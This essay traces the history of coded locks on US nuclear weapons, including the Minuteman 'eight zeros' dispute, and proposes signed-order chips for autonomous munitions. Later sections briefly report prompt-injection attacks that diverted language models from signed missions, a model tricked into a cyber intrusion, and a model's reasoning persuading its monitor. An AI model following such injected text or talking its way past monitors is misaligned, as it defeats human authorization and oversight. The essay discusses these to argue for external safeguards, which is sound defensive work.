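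Whether PALs reduced the total danger depends on how many extra weapons they led to. If the number of weapons grows by 60 percent, the risk per weapon has to fall by 37.5 percent to keep the total risk the same. If the number triples, it has to fall by two thirds. A good lock could easily achieve this for unauthorized use, but it does nothing about accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unlocked weapon carries one unit of risk from unauthorized use and one from accidents, and that a lock removes 90 percent of the first. Replacing one unlocked weapon with three locked ones then cuts the risk of unauthorized use from 1 to 0.3 but raises the risk of accidents from 1 to 3, so the total rises from 2 to 3.3.

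When weapons were kept near the front, a fast Soviet advance could force a president to choose between releasing the codes and losing the weapons. A lock prevents the enemy from using a captured shell, but it does not remove the pressure to fire the shell before the enemy arrives.

If the United States would have sent the same weapons even without the locks, the locks were almost entirely beneficial. This is plausible for many of the weapons, since about 500 warheads had gone to allied forces before locks were available. The most dangerous period was probably the years just after 1962, when many warheads had arrived without their locks. The plan to lock those weapons had made wider deployment acceptable, but it could not make deployment safer until the locks were installed.

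### What the absence of unauthorized use can prove

As far as the public knows, nobody has ever fired or detonated a nuclear weapon without authority. This is true of British bombs with a simple key as well as American bombs with twelve-digit codes. Both supporters of locks and the officers who said locks were unnecessary can cite this record in their favor.

American missile submarines are a useful comparison because the same force operated for about 37 years before its coded system was complete and has operated for about 29 years since. Suppose the chance of an unauthorized launch, p, was the same every year. The chance of n years without one is then

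(1 − p)^n.

Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest annual risk that is still plausible given the record, which is about 7.8 percent for the 37 years without the system and about 9.8 percent for the 29 years with it. The limit is higher for the later period only because that period is shorter, so the record cannot show whether the system made the submarines safer.

The record does rule out extreme claims, such as that submarine crews without coded locks were likely to start a war every few years. If the annual risk of a launch had been 25 percent before 1997, the chance of 37 years without one would have been about 1 in 42,000. But an annual risk of 1 percent, which would be terrible for a weapon that can destroy cities, would leave a 69 percent chance of no launch in 37 years.

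A documented case of a lock stopping an officer who tried to arm a bomb would be better evidence that the locks work, but governments have little reason to publish one. The years without unauthorized use have also been mostly years of peace. Wiesner wanted locks partly for combat, and no nuclear power has yet fought a war in which its forces expected to use these weapons.

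## The Minuteman unlock code and the dispute over eight zeros

Kennedy's 1962 order for permissive action links (PALs) did not cover the Minuteman missile, which was central to the American deterrent in the late 1960s. According to a popular story, the missile still had a coded lock, but Strategic Air Command (SAC) made it worthless by setting the unlock code to eight zeros. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told the story in 2004, and the Air Force denied it to Congress in 2014. SAC's own history supports Blair on the point most important for civilian control, which is that crews could unlock their missiles without receiving a code from outside until 1977. It is much less certain that the code was 00000000.

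### From the order to the launch

At its peak, the Minuteman force had 1,000 missiles in unmanned silos. A crew of two in each launch control center controlled ten missiles, and five centers made up a squadron of 50. In the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, a launch begins with an alarm and a coded message over a speaker. The officers verify the message, unlock a small red safe and take out two launch keys.

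At that point, turning the keys would still not have launched the missiles. The crew first had to enable the missiles, a step that Major Christopher Picinni, in an interview with Air Force Global Strike Command, compared to cocking a pistol before pulling the trigger.

Blair (2015) described the procedure from a technical manual in force in June 1973. Each control center had an enable panel with eight thumbwheels (small numbered wheels turned by hand) and a triangular switch, normally pointing straight up. The wheels were set to 00000000. To enable the missiles, an officer turned the switch 45 degrees to the right. The panel then supplied a "secure code" to another panel, from which the crew transmitted the enable command.

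A decoder on the missile checked that command. *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024), a reconstruction from published documents, describes it as an electromechanical device that kept the first-stage motor from igniting until the correct 27 bits arrived. Probably 24 of these were the code and three were padding. The device seems to have worked like a combination lock, with a wheel that moved one position for each bit. A single wrong pin would jam the wheel; otherwise it could turn far enough to close the circuit to the igniters.

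Only then would the keys work. Turning them cast one of the two votes that a launch normally needed. A single vote started a timer, and another center could cancel the vote before the time ran out. Blair (2014) wrote in *Mad Fiction* that the delay was thirty minutes or more, and that if nobody canceled, one crew's vote would launch the whole squadron.

All of this equipment was in the control center or in the missile's launch system, so a thief who took a warhead off its missile would have left the lock behind. Blair and many others call the lock a PAL, though under Bellovin's distinction it counts as use control.

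The unlock code was also separate from the launch code, which was part of the launch command. The missile checked the launch code against values in its computer and in a removable plug. This code differed for every pairing of control center and missile, and Blair's claim was not about it.

### A lock for the crew to open

The idea of enabling the missiles separately predates NSAM 160. In July 1961 McNamara sent the secretary of the Air Force a memorandum about the Minuteman's flexibility and safety. The Air Force appointed a study group under James Fletcher of the Space General Corporation, with members from Harvard, Caltech, RAND, Bell Telephone Laboratories and the CIA. The group delivered the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) on 27 September, just over eight months before Kennedy signed NSAM 160.

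The group worried mainly about automation. Around a thousand wires ran from each control center into a network that joined 50 missiles, and a fault or a mistake might launch all of them. Engineers had calculated extremely low odds of an accidental launch, but the group thought such small probabilities had "very little meaning" because it was much more likely that the engineers had overlooked the worst way the system could fail.

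The group worried that a stray electrical signal could unlock the decoder, which at that stage had 2^18, or 262,144, possible codes. Such a signal might produce about ten codes a second, and the group estimated that this would probably trigger a launch within about 15 hours. The arithmetic supports that estimate, since 15 hours allows 540,000 random tries, which gives about an 87 percent chance of hitting the right code. The group wanted the decoder to wait at least a minute after each wrong code, which would raise the average time to hit the right one by chance from about seven hours to about six months.

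For further protection, the group considered stationing an officer in a hardened room next to each silo to keep the igniter's power disconnected until he received a separate order. The Air Force's missile developers estimated that this plan, which required officers at 600 silos around the clock, would double the operating cost over five years.

The group settled for a switch in the control center that let the crew enable its ten missiles over a separate set of wires. The first remaining problem it listed was that the enable system would be in the same room as the launch officer. The switch would protect well against electrical faults, because a stray signal could not turn it, but much less well against the crew. The officers were supposed to wait for an order before enabling the missiles, but they did not need a code from headquarters to do it.

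No published document connects the 1961 proposal to the 1973 panel, but they closely resemble each other. In both, a crew member enabled ten missiles by turning a switch in the control center. If the panel was based on the proposal, crews could unlock their missiles because a group of mostly civilian scientists had accepted that arrangement, and SAC would not have needed to sabotage anything.

SAC had still influenced the design more than civilians had. The group complained that the developers had consulted SAC early, and that SAC's requests were "not at all coincident" with what the Defense Department and the president's science advisers would have wanted. It believed the Air Force could have had all the proposed safety features two or three years earlier. In December 1961 and January 1962, SAC sent messages about how the group's changes would affect the missile program. The declassified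 index lists only the subjects of these messages, which may reflect worry about delay as much as opposition to safeguards.

Whether to put a PAL on the Minuteman was a separate question, and in August 1963 the Department of Defense postponed it to wait for a feasibility report. In their later dispute, neither Blair nor the Air Force cited a document showing what McNamara decided after that.

### Blair's claim and the Air Force's denial

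In January 2004 Blair asked McNamara what he had believed in the 1960s about the locks on the Minuteman. McNamara answered that he had personally seen to their installation and considered them essential. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts that Blair then told him the Air Force had installed the locks but everyone knew the combination. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara replied, and asked who had authorized it.

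Blair wrote that SAC had quietly set the locks to all zeros to get around the safeguard. His launch checklist told crews to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialed in any digit other than zero. He thought SAC worried far less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might interfere with a wartime order.

Blair was a launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate* (Jacobson, 2018). He was a good witness to the checklist and the position of the wheels because he had worked with both. But he was not in a position to see SAC make its decision in the 1960s, and he cited no order, letter or witness for it. His claim about motive is therefore an inference, though he stated it confidently.

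McNamara's shock is good evidence of what he believed in 2004, but he was recalling events from some forty years earlier. He may have ordered a coded lock that SAC then defeated, or he may have been remembering the launch enable system. He could reasonably have thought of that system as a lock if he didn't know the crew could open it. The first missiles, which became operational in 1962, are unlikely to have had the kind of PAL Kennedy ordered for Europe, given the decision to wait for a feasibility report.

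The story spread widely online in 2013, and some retellings introduced errors. Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos* dated the zeros to just after McNamara left office and put the number of missiles at 50. Blair's article gives no such date, and he wrote of a force of 1,000. Fifty is the size of one squadron. Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020) applied the zeros to the whole nuclear arsenal, but Blair's claim was only about the Minuteman. Weapons in Europe had different locks with their own codes.

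The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the reports were true. In January 2014, the Pentagon answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*. Blair later quoted the denial as covering both enabling and launching, but Nextgov and Commonplace Facts give only "enable." The dispute is about enabling, since the launch command had its own code.

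The Air Force also told Congress that enabling and launching were separate processes, and that a launch required two control centers and codes that the centers did not store. Blair objected that the Air Force had described the procedure as if it had been in place throughout the 1970s, without mentioning that SAC changed both the equipment and the checklist in 1977. The Air Force's answer included a picture of the new panel. If Blair described the answer fairly, it was misleading, because Congress had asked about 1962 to 1977.

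### The manuals and SAC's own history

Blair published his full reply in March 2015, with evidence he had not given in 2004. In the 1973 manual, the thumbwheels stand at 00000000 "under normal conditions." At step 5 of the launch checklist, a crew member moves the switch to "enable." No step requires the crew to change the wheels or look for an unlock code in the launch order.

In a manual revised on 1 March 1978, the normal setting is P7P7P7P7P7P7. A new step in the launch checklist, 16A, requires a crew member to set the wheels to an unlock code "in accordance with SAC directives" before turning the switch. Blair added that no earlier manual in the series, going back to 1962, had mentioned unlock codes.

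Blair compared manuals for two different missiles, a problem he did not discuss. The 1973 manual is for the Minuteman II (LGM-30F), and the 1978 manual is for the Minuteman III (LGM-30G). On their own, they might show only that the two models had different panels. Two editions of the same manual, one from before 1977 and one from after, would be a better test. The Minuteman III manual dates from November 1975, so an edition before the 1978 one must have existed, but Blair did not quote it.

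SAC's official history for 1977 largely removes this doubt. It describes a program called Rivet Save, which required SAC to end each control center's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from the center. SAC also had to install a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew had received an unlock code, which would arrive in the same message that authorized the launch.

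SAC's historians finished this volume in August 1978, long before the dispute over the zeros began. They were describing their own command's program and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of the old arrangement. If SAC removed the code, it must have been there before, so until Rivet Save a crew had everything it needed inside the control center to enable its missiles. The passage doesn't give the code's digits or make clear whether the officers knew the code or only had a panel that contained it.

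### Was 00000000 the code?

Blair believed the zeros were the code. If so, the missile's decoder would respond to what the panel sent with all eight wheels at zero, and a secret number instead would have blocked the crew as well as the later unlock code did.

But the zeros may have been a neutral setting, with the real code stored inside the panel. To illustrate with an invented code and rule, suppose the missile unlocks when it receives 48291573. The panel adds each digit on the wheels to the matching digit of a stored number and keeps only the last digit of each sum. If the stored number is 48291573 and the wheels are set to zero, the panel sends 48291573, and an officer only has to turn the switch.

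SAC could then have turned the same equipment into a real lock by changing the stored number. If the panel held 17530642 instead, the crew would have to dial in 31761931 to produce the number the missile required. Headquarters could keep 31761931 and send it with a launch order. SAC would not have to alter the missile, and neither the panel nor the order would contain the full code.

No public source gives the actual rule, but several pieces of evidence favor a stored code:

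- The 1973 manual has the panel supplying a "secure code" when the switch turns. That would be an odd name for eight zeros that every crew could see. The Air Force used the same term for the code that the missile's decoder expected.
- On a later version of the panel, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, enabling a missile takes an unlock code from the launch order together with a secure code in the panel.
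- Blair himself wrote in 2014 that before 1977 crews needed no unlock code at all. This fits a neutral setting better than it fits a secret code that happened to be 00000000.

Blair's experience as a launch officer cannot settle the dispute. He was certain that the missiles would not respond unless the wheels were set to zero, and he was probably right, but that would also be true if zero were a neutral setting. In the invented example, an officer who bumped the last wheel to 1 would send 48291574, and the missile would reject it. The checklist would tell him to check for zeros whether they were the code or a neutral setting.

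The stored code is the likelier explanation, though the evidence doesn't prove it. If it is correct, Blair and the Air Force were both telling the truth about the zeros, because crews had to leave the wheels at 00000000 while the missiles received some other number. The Air Force's denial would then be accurate but evasive, since the code mattered only if a crew needed something from outside to unlock its missiles. Crews needed nothing from outside because any crew could switch on the panel that stored the number, so the code restrained them no more than eight zeros would have.

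### SAC's attitude to locks

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, thought Blair was right about the larger history. Commonplace Facts quotes him as saying that the Air Force, and SAC in particular, generally resisted technical safeguards because they might make the weapons harder to use in a war. SAC cared more about the "always" half of the always/never dilemma.

SAC's treatment of bombs fits this description. According to Blair, bombs in storage on SAC's bases had active PALs, which would have guarded against the use of a stolen weapon. When crews loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft, they "zeroed out" these locks and relied on the coded switch in the aircraft. SAC was evidently willing to lock a weapon that it did not expect to use soon. A Minuteman was almost always on alert, so the same practice would have left it unlocked nearly all the time.

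This preference reflected a real worry, which Lemnitzer had raised in 1962, that troops cut off from headquarters would have weapons that did not work. Wiesner had proposed sending the unlock code with the order, which adds little to the message. Blair noted in 2015 that a launch order containing the code was about as long as a tweet.

SAC's general dislike of locks does not prove that it deliberately defeated this one. The compromise of 1961 explains why crews could enable the missiles, without assuming that SAC defied anyone. SAC's attitude may better explain why the arrangement lasted so long. The group had described its switch as a way to markedly improve safety in time for the first missiles, and had suggested that the Air Force consider completely redesigning the control system. Sixteen years later, crews could still enable their missiles without a code from outside.

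### Why SAC changed the panels

SAC wanted to save money on crews. Before 1977, two crews shared a tour of 36 to 40 hours at each site, according to the National Park Service. They took turns of eight or twelve hours underground and rested in a building above. Craig Manson, a former launch officer, remembered the longer tours as "really draining physiologically." In July 1977 SAC replaced them with a 24-hour shift worked by one crew, which cut the number of officers at each site from four to two.

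Two people cannot both stay alert for 24 hours, so SAC decided to let one sleep while the other kept watch. A former officer at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota gives a similar account in *Rainbow Arc of Fire* (2012). He writes that the Air Force released officers who wanted to leave early and then changed the rules for those who stayed. Nuclear Companion reports that the number of Minuteman crew members fell by a third.

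Letting one crew member sleep on duty conflicted with the two-person rule, since a sleeping officer cannot see what his colleague is doing. Blair wrote that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that the Air Force had ignored it. Manson recalled that they were not supposed to. Once SAC permitted the practice, it needed another check on the officer who was awake, and the new panel provided one. According to the command history, the panel was meant to prevent an unauthorized launch while one crew member slept.

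The panel stopped a lone officer from enabling the missiles while his colleague slept, and it also stopped two officers acting together, or even the crews of all five control centers in a squadron. The code was kept outside the control centers, so somebody outside had to agree too, at least until headquarters released the code.

Blair had been pressing for such a change since leaving the Air Force in 1974, first in letters and then through members of Congress. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article arguing that terrorists might seize a control center and that the Air Force should activate the locks. In his 2004 column, Blair follows his account of the article with the sentence "The locks were activated in 1977," from which readers could infer that the article prompted the activation. It may have helped, but SAC recorded the more mundane reason, which Blair himself gave in 2015.

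About fifteen years after Kennedy signed NSAM 160, the Minuteman got a lock that its crews could not open, because SAC wanted to employ fewer officers. The published passage from the history mentions no order from a president or a secretary of defense, but it is short, and civilians in the Pentagon may have insisted on the new panel before they would approve the staffing cut.

### Crew discipline since 1977

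Crews still rest in turns, and the Department of Defense says at least one officer is always awake. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, the commander of the missile force, told the Associated Press that an officer could rest only if the blast door to the control center was shut. The AP had found that some officers napped with the door open, according to Business Insider's *The Door Between Terrorists And Secret Launch Codes Reportedly Left Ajar During Nap Time*.

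An intruder who walked through that open door would have found some codes, because crews load several kinds into their equipment. An officer at Minot told SpaceWar that changing codes meant swapping those that let the missiles communicate and launch. If SAC's successors had kept the 1977 system, the unlock code would not have been among them. Before Rivet Save, an intruder would have found everything needed to enable ten missiles.

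In January 2014, the month of the Air Force's denial, investigators looking into drug use by missile officers found that others had been cheating on a monthly proficiency test. World Politics Review's *Cheating Scandal Unfolds Amid Debate Over U.S. Nuclear Strategy* reports that the Air Force suspended 34 launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which held 150 of the country's 450 land-based missiles. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* reports that 92 officers had lost their certification by the end of the investigation. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered a review of the entire nuclear force and gave senior officials 60 days to carry out an action plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

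The two-person rule works only if an officer will object when a colleague breaks the rules, and dozens of officers at Malmstrom broke the same rule by cheating on a test. Cheating is far less serious than launching a missile without an order, and there is no sign that any of these officers considered doing that.

The U.S. Air Force study group had anticipated the difficulty in 1961. Its members were more uncertain about how launch crews would behave than about any of the equipment, and they described crew duty as an assignment in which "the well done job is doing nothing." They also warned against multiplying each officer's odds of misconduct as if the officers acted independently. They wrote that people in similar surroundings tend to behave alike, and gave the example of aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers, which came in spurts.

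## Building an authorization check into an autonomous weapon

In the summer of 2014, the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. Later that year, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2014) proposed giving conventional arms a mechanism to disable them remotely, in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published in Scientific American. He cited the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on American nuclear weapons, as a sign that the technology already existed.

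In Zittrain's simplest design, a tank or an antiaircraft missile would stop working on a set date unless it received a coded renewal signal from a satellite. In Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons* (2014), he suggested that the owning country could digitally sign a new code every six months or so, and that crews could also enter it by hand. The owner would renew the weapons routinely and stop only if someone stole them.

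Requiring a weapon's authorization to be renewed protects against theft better than relying on a signal to turn the weapon off, because a thief could block the "off" signal and keep a working weapon. Blocking the renewal would leave the weapon useless. But an enemy could also jam renewals to disable weapons that are still in the right hands, so the always/never dilemma remains.

In the comments on Schneier on Security's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a blog post about the essay, one reader pointed out that munitions may sit in bunkers for twenty years with their power completely off, so nothing would keep the clock running. He also criticized an idea Zittrain had mentioned, a missile that uses GPS to work only within a certain region. Jammers, he said, were available for a couple of hundred dollars. If the missile needed a GPS signal to work, the enemy could disable it from a distance.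 If it worked without one, a terrorist with a jammer could use it in Newark. Another commenter thought that anyone who had a weapon for long enough could remove the switch. These are only readers' comments, but the objections are good and apply to autonomous weapons too.

Zittrain warned that governments might send more weapons abroad if they expected to be able to switch them off later, leaving the world worse off than before if the switches proved easy to get around. Something similar had happened with PALs. The prospect of locks helped Kennedy decide to resume shipments to allied forces, and many warheads arrived before their locks did.

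Zittrain also expected many buyers to go elsewhere if the supplier controlled the switch. Fortune (March 2025) reported fears that the United States might have hidden a kill switch in the F-35 fighter's software, but the Pentagon's F-35 office denied that there was one. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of one, but noted that virtually all F-35s depend on proprietary American support. Control over such support can give a supplier much of the power of a kill switch.

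### The switch, the order and the chip

People choose a nuclear weapon's target before anyone unlocks it, so the PAL can open early and stay open. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets after launch, and nobody knows exactly what it will attack until it is about to do so. Its lock therefore needs to check the order again just before the weapon attacks, and the order has to limit what the weapon may attack.

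A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The best place for a lock is probably the circuit that carries energy to the detonator, because every explosive attack needs it. Bellovin's rule for PALs was to block a path that no use of the weapon can avoid. A lock on the launcher would do nothing after takeoff, and other software might bypass a lock in the flight software. With the detonator circuit locked, the munition could still hit someone, but it would do far less damage without exploding.

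*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), an early proposal for coded keys on armed drones, puts a switch on the aircraft and recommends others on the missiles it carries. The missile switches are a sensible addition, since someone can move a missile from one drone to another. The paper does not resolve who should have the keys.

PAL codes have at most twelve digits because people have to enter them under terrible conditions. A computer can load an order into a munition through a cable, so the order can be much longer and carry a digital signature. The munition needs only the signer's public key to check the signature, so someone who captures the munition and takes it apart finds nothing that would let them sign new orders.

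*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a signed order of this kind for robots whose plans come from a language model. The order specifies the robot, the actions and objects allowed, the region, numerical limits, a time window and the level of approval. Software puts the order into a standard format, computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint. The original request in ordinary language is kept only to explain the order to people, so the robot never has to interpret a phrase like "near the bridge".

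The system also records where each piece of information came from. A camera may report an obstacle, but only an operator or supervisor may change the destination. In one example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to Station 101 when its camera reads a notice saying that the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The language model may accept the notice as valid and plan a safe route to the wrong station. A separate program compares the plan with the signed order and rejects the plan. An enemy could use a painted sign or a false radio message to try the same trick on a weapon.

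Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, argued in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that this check must be outside the AI model. Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but Oktenli objected that nothing in a weapon's wiring guarantees it. He cited a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organizations. Oktenli wants a separate mechanism at the point of action, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI does not control. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and that one model's reasoning could persuade an automated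 monitor. These findings are a further reason not to rely on a model to check itself.

In a munition, the separate mechanism could be a chip that holds the public key, reads the order and controls the switch in the detonator circuit. The AI model would send the chip a request to attack, and the chip would close the switch only if the order covered the requested attack.

If the chip blocks a strike, the munition still has to come down somewhere. Oktenli proposes that a system pause for a limited time before a serious action and abort if it still lacks authority. For a loitering munition, aborting could mean flying home, landing, or crashing unarmed in an empty area that planners chose beforehand. He would also require more authority for actions with higher stakes. A drone might reposition itself or collect more sensor data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would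 need a person's approval.

Many PALs lock after too many wrong codes, but this feature would be harmful here. A lockout would add almost no protection, because an enemy has practically no chance of guessing a signature however many tries the chip allows. It would also let an enemy disable the munitions by sending a series of false orders.

### An order for 40 munitions

Here is an invented example. An artillery unit has 40 loitering munitions, and their chips accept orders only from one key holder, meaning a person whose signature they require. On the morning of an attack the key holder signs this order:

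| Part of the order | Content | What the chip compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The serial numbers of the 40 munitions | Its own serial number |
| Area | A rectangle 10 km by 6 km | The munition's position |
| Target class | Air-defense radars | The AI model's label for the target |
| Window | 06:00 to 12:00 | A clock |
| Limit | At most 12 releases | A count of releases |
| Order number | 117 | The last number it accepted |

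A release means that a chip closes the detonator circuit for an attack.

At 08:15, the AI model on one munition labels an object as an air-defense radar and sends the chip a request to attack. The chip has already verified the signature on the order. It now confirms that the munition is inside the authorized rectangle, that the time window is open, that the label matches a target type in the order, and that the order's limit on releases has not been reached. It then closes the firing circuit. Five minutes later, another munition finds a tank. Its chip leaves the circuit open because the order doesn't cover tanks, and the munition keeps searching.

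**An altered order.** An officer thinks 12 releases are too few and changes the number in the order to 40. The signature covers the whole order, so it no longer matches, and the chips reject the entire order. Ed25519, a common signature method that Chepuri and Srivastava mention, is designed so that forging a new signature takes about 2^128 operations, or roughly 10^22 years at a billion operations a second. It would be easier to steal the private key or persuade the key holder to sign the altered order.

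Munitions stored for twenty years also need a signature method that will still be secure when they leave storage. Chepuri and Srivastava mention one designed to resist quantum computers. Its smallest standard signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, but the extra size matters little if the order arrives by cable.

If a munition launches at 11:50 and finds a radar at 12:10, after its order has expired, the chip refuses to authorize the attack and the munition aborts. This works only if the munition's clock is right. The clock won't be set when the munition comes out of storage, so the crew would have to load a signed time message along with the order. The chip should reject any time earlier than the latest one it has recorded, and any order whose number is not higher than the last, so that nobody can reuse yesterday's order by setting the clock back. A small memory can keep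 the latest time and order number without power.

An enemy who records the order as it passes over a radio link learns where the attack will come, which may be very valuable, but he can use the order to unlock only the same 40 munitions. Unlike an unlocked nuclear weapon, a munition captured with the order already loaded can be used only until noon, inside the rectangle, and against air-defense radars, which are presumably the enemy's own.

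The protection is weaker if the captor can fool the munition's sensors. He could send false GPS signals that place the munition inside the rectangle while it flies toward the other side's radars. A chip could compare GPS with a second navigation method, such as matching the ground below to a stored map, and withhold authorization if the two gave different positions. After noon the weapon is locked and the captor cannot sign a new order, but he has unlimited time to take it apart.

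The key holder could also cancel the order by radio, but the enemy may jam the signal. A short authorization window is a more reliable limit because it closes even if no message gets through.

### Sharing 12 releases among 40 munitions

Each chip can check the area, the class and the time by itself, but to enforce the limit of 12 it needs a count of how many of the other munitions have attacked. If all 40 munitions lose contact with one another, each chip will count only its own releases, and all 40 could attack without any chip detecting a violation.

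The munitions can enforce the limit by communicating, so that each release reduces a shared count before the next one happens. Alternatively, the key holder can set a quota for each munition in advance, for example by allowing 12 munitions one release each and the other 28 none. Those 28 might still be useful for finding targets or drawing fire.

The fixed quota is safe but wasteful. Suppose that each munition independently has a 30 percent chance of finding a permitted target during the window. The average results would be:

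| Arrangement | Contact needed | Average number of attacks | Can the total exceed 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each munition counts only its own releases | None | 12.0 | Yes, about 42 percent of the time |
| 12 munitions with one release each | None | 3.6 | No |
| Four groups of ten, with three releases per group | Within each group | About 9.8 | No |
| One count shared by all 40 | Among all 40 | About 10.9 | No |

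Even quite small groups get most of the benefit of sharing a count. Ten munitions flying near one another could share one by short-range radio, which is harder to jam from far away than a link to headquarters. Under these assumptions, groups of ten would make only about a tenth fewer attacks than if all 40 munitions shared one count.

Groups still have to deal with lost messages. One method treats each release as a numbered right that only one munition may have at a time. A munition that is running out of battery can pass its right to another, but it must delete its own copy before sending the message. Otherwise both munitions could have the right, and the group could make one attack too many. If the message is lost after the deletion, no munition has the right, and the group makes one attack fewer than the order allowed.

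*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a single-use permission of this kind in software. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same permission at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a permission while another tried to cancel it, and no action followed a cancellation. But all the requests went to one record in one computer's memory, and a lock on that record put them in order. Forty munitions spread over 60 square kilometers can share such a record only if they can communicate with it, so the test supports a shared count only where the radio works.

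### What engineers have tested

In Wu and colleagues' design, a permission applies to one exact action. It expires, the issuer can revoke it, and it becomes void if anyone changes the action or the version of the policy behind it. They tested the design with money transfers, using a short Python program. All 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks gave the expected result. Earlier tests, during development, had shown that two parts of the program gave different reasons for rejecting an order with no target. The order would have been rejected either way, but engineers should want to find such ambiguities before they build a weapon. Wu and colleagues leave physical actions to future work.

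Chepuri and Srivastava tested their check against two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. They tried to divert the models from a signed mission in 240 trials, and the model complied in 109 of them, about 45 percent. The separate program rejected all 109 unauthorized actions. This was expected, because a program that compares a plan with a fixed list will reject every mismatch unless it contains a bug. The more useful finding is how often the models complied. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet run the system on a robot or in a robot simulator.

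*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed plan for enforcing rules in hardware, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which is meant for AI agents in general. In the military version, a planner writes a mission plan in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with rules that a computer can apply. An officer's approval also serves as the signature. Before launch, some of the rules are loaded onto a dedicated chip inside the vehicle. The chip checks every maneuver against them, even without a radio link. Computers at headquarters apply the other rules to the records the vehicle sends once it is back in contact.

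A mission plan in AULA limits the area, the period and the target classes, much like the hypothetical order above. If the vehicle is out of contact, its authority ends when it reaches any of those limits. When the vehicle receives a cancellation, its hardware stops it immediately. A commander and a legal officer must both approve certain kinds of attack through separately run systems. Each system supplies part of a credential, so an enemy who breaks into one cannot authorize force.

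Blycha and colleagues cite a provisional patent application for the chip but do not report a working one. Their example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave the architecture's use in lethal weapons to a later paper. They are running simulations of the wider architecture on a supercomputer but have not published the results. They say they still need to specify which attacks the system should withstand, which is a serious gap because an enemy will try to defeat it.

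Oktenli's essay describes a requirement but reports no device. In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he lists 13 simulations and asks for support to test his approach on physical systems.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a related idea, computer chips that run a task only after receiving a valid signature for it. It rates the idea as moderately feasible within two to five years, but warns that such a limit could be very hard to make robust on existing hardware. A chip in a munition would be simpler to design in that it has to check only a short list of conditions rather than a whole computing task, but it would be harder to protect because the enemy may recover the munition.

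Engineers have shown in software that a system can check a signature and compare a request with a list. None of these projects has reported testing such a lock in a weapon, let alone under jamming or after capture. Testers could use existing Pentagon procedures. Another 2026 essay from the Modern War Institute notes that the Defense Department's manual for testing autonomous systems calls for electronic attack and deliberately misleading inputs. The essay proposes stating the conditions under which software may carry out an attack that people have approved in advance, so that testers can check them before anyone uses the weapon.

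### Replacement parts

A nuclear warhead is hard to rebuild. On a Columbia University web page, Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to removing tonsils by starting at the other end of the body. A loitering munition is much simpler. Its airframe and motor may resemble those of a hobby drone, its explosive could come from an artillery shell, and anyone who has the software can copy it. A commenter on Schneier on Security thought most adults with hand tools could replace the switch in a conventional weapon.

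Designers can make the lock harder to bypass by tying it to the part that is hardest to replace. They could store the target-recognition software in encrypted form and have the chip decrypt it only after verifying an order. A thief would still get an airframe and an explosive, but not an autonomous weapon. The encryption would help less as good target-recognition software became easier to obtain elsewhere.

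How much the objection matters depends on whom the lock is meant to stop. An enemy with a workshop and a few months will probably defeat it. An officer who suddenly decides to exceed his orders has much less time, and to rebuild 40 munitions he would need helpers, spare parts and a way to hide the work. Kennedy's advisers thought the simple PAL of 1962 was worth having even though it would have delayed a skilled intruder by only a few hours.

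An authorization lock is least effective against a government that no longer wants it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states might use special chips to prove to one another that their drones require a human in the loop. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), calls preventing a state from replacing the chip during a conflict "a very difficult problem." Even if the chip could not be removed, the state could build other drones without it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which cites PALs as a precedent for building limits into weapons, acknowledges that such limits would require protection against tampering and a way to check that the United States was not building unrestricted replacements. That check would be harder than counting missile silos, because small drones are far easier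 to hide.

### Updates that change the order

The key holder in the example authorized attacks on air-defense radars. In practice, "air-defense radar" means whatever the munition's AI model labels as one. Suppose the model wrongly gives this label to one civilian truck in 1,000, and the munitions will encounter 300 civilian trucks. On average, they will misidentify 0.3 trucks. A technician then installs an update that finds more radars but mislabels one truck in 100, which raises the average to 3. The order's wording and signature haven't changed, so the chip will still accept it, but the key holder has in effect authorized something much more dangerous.

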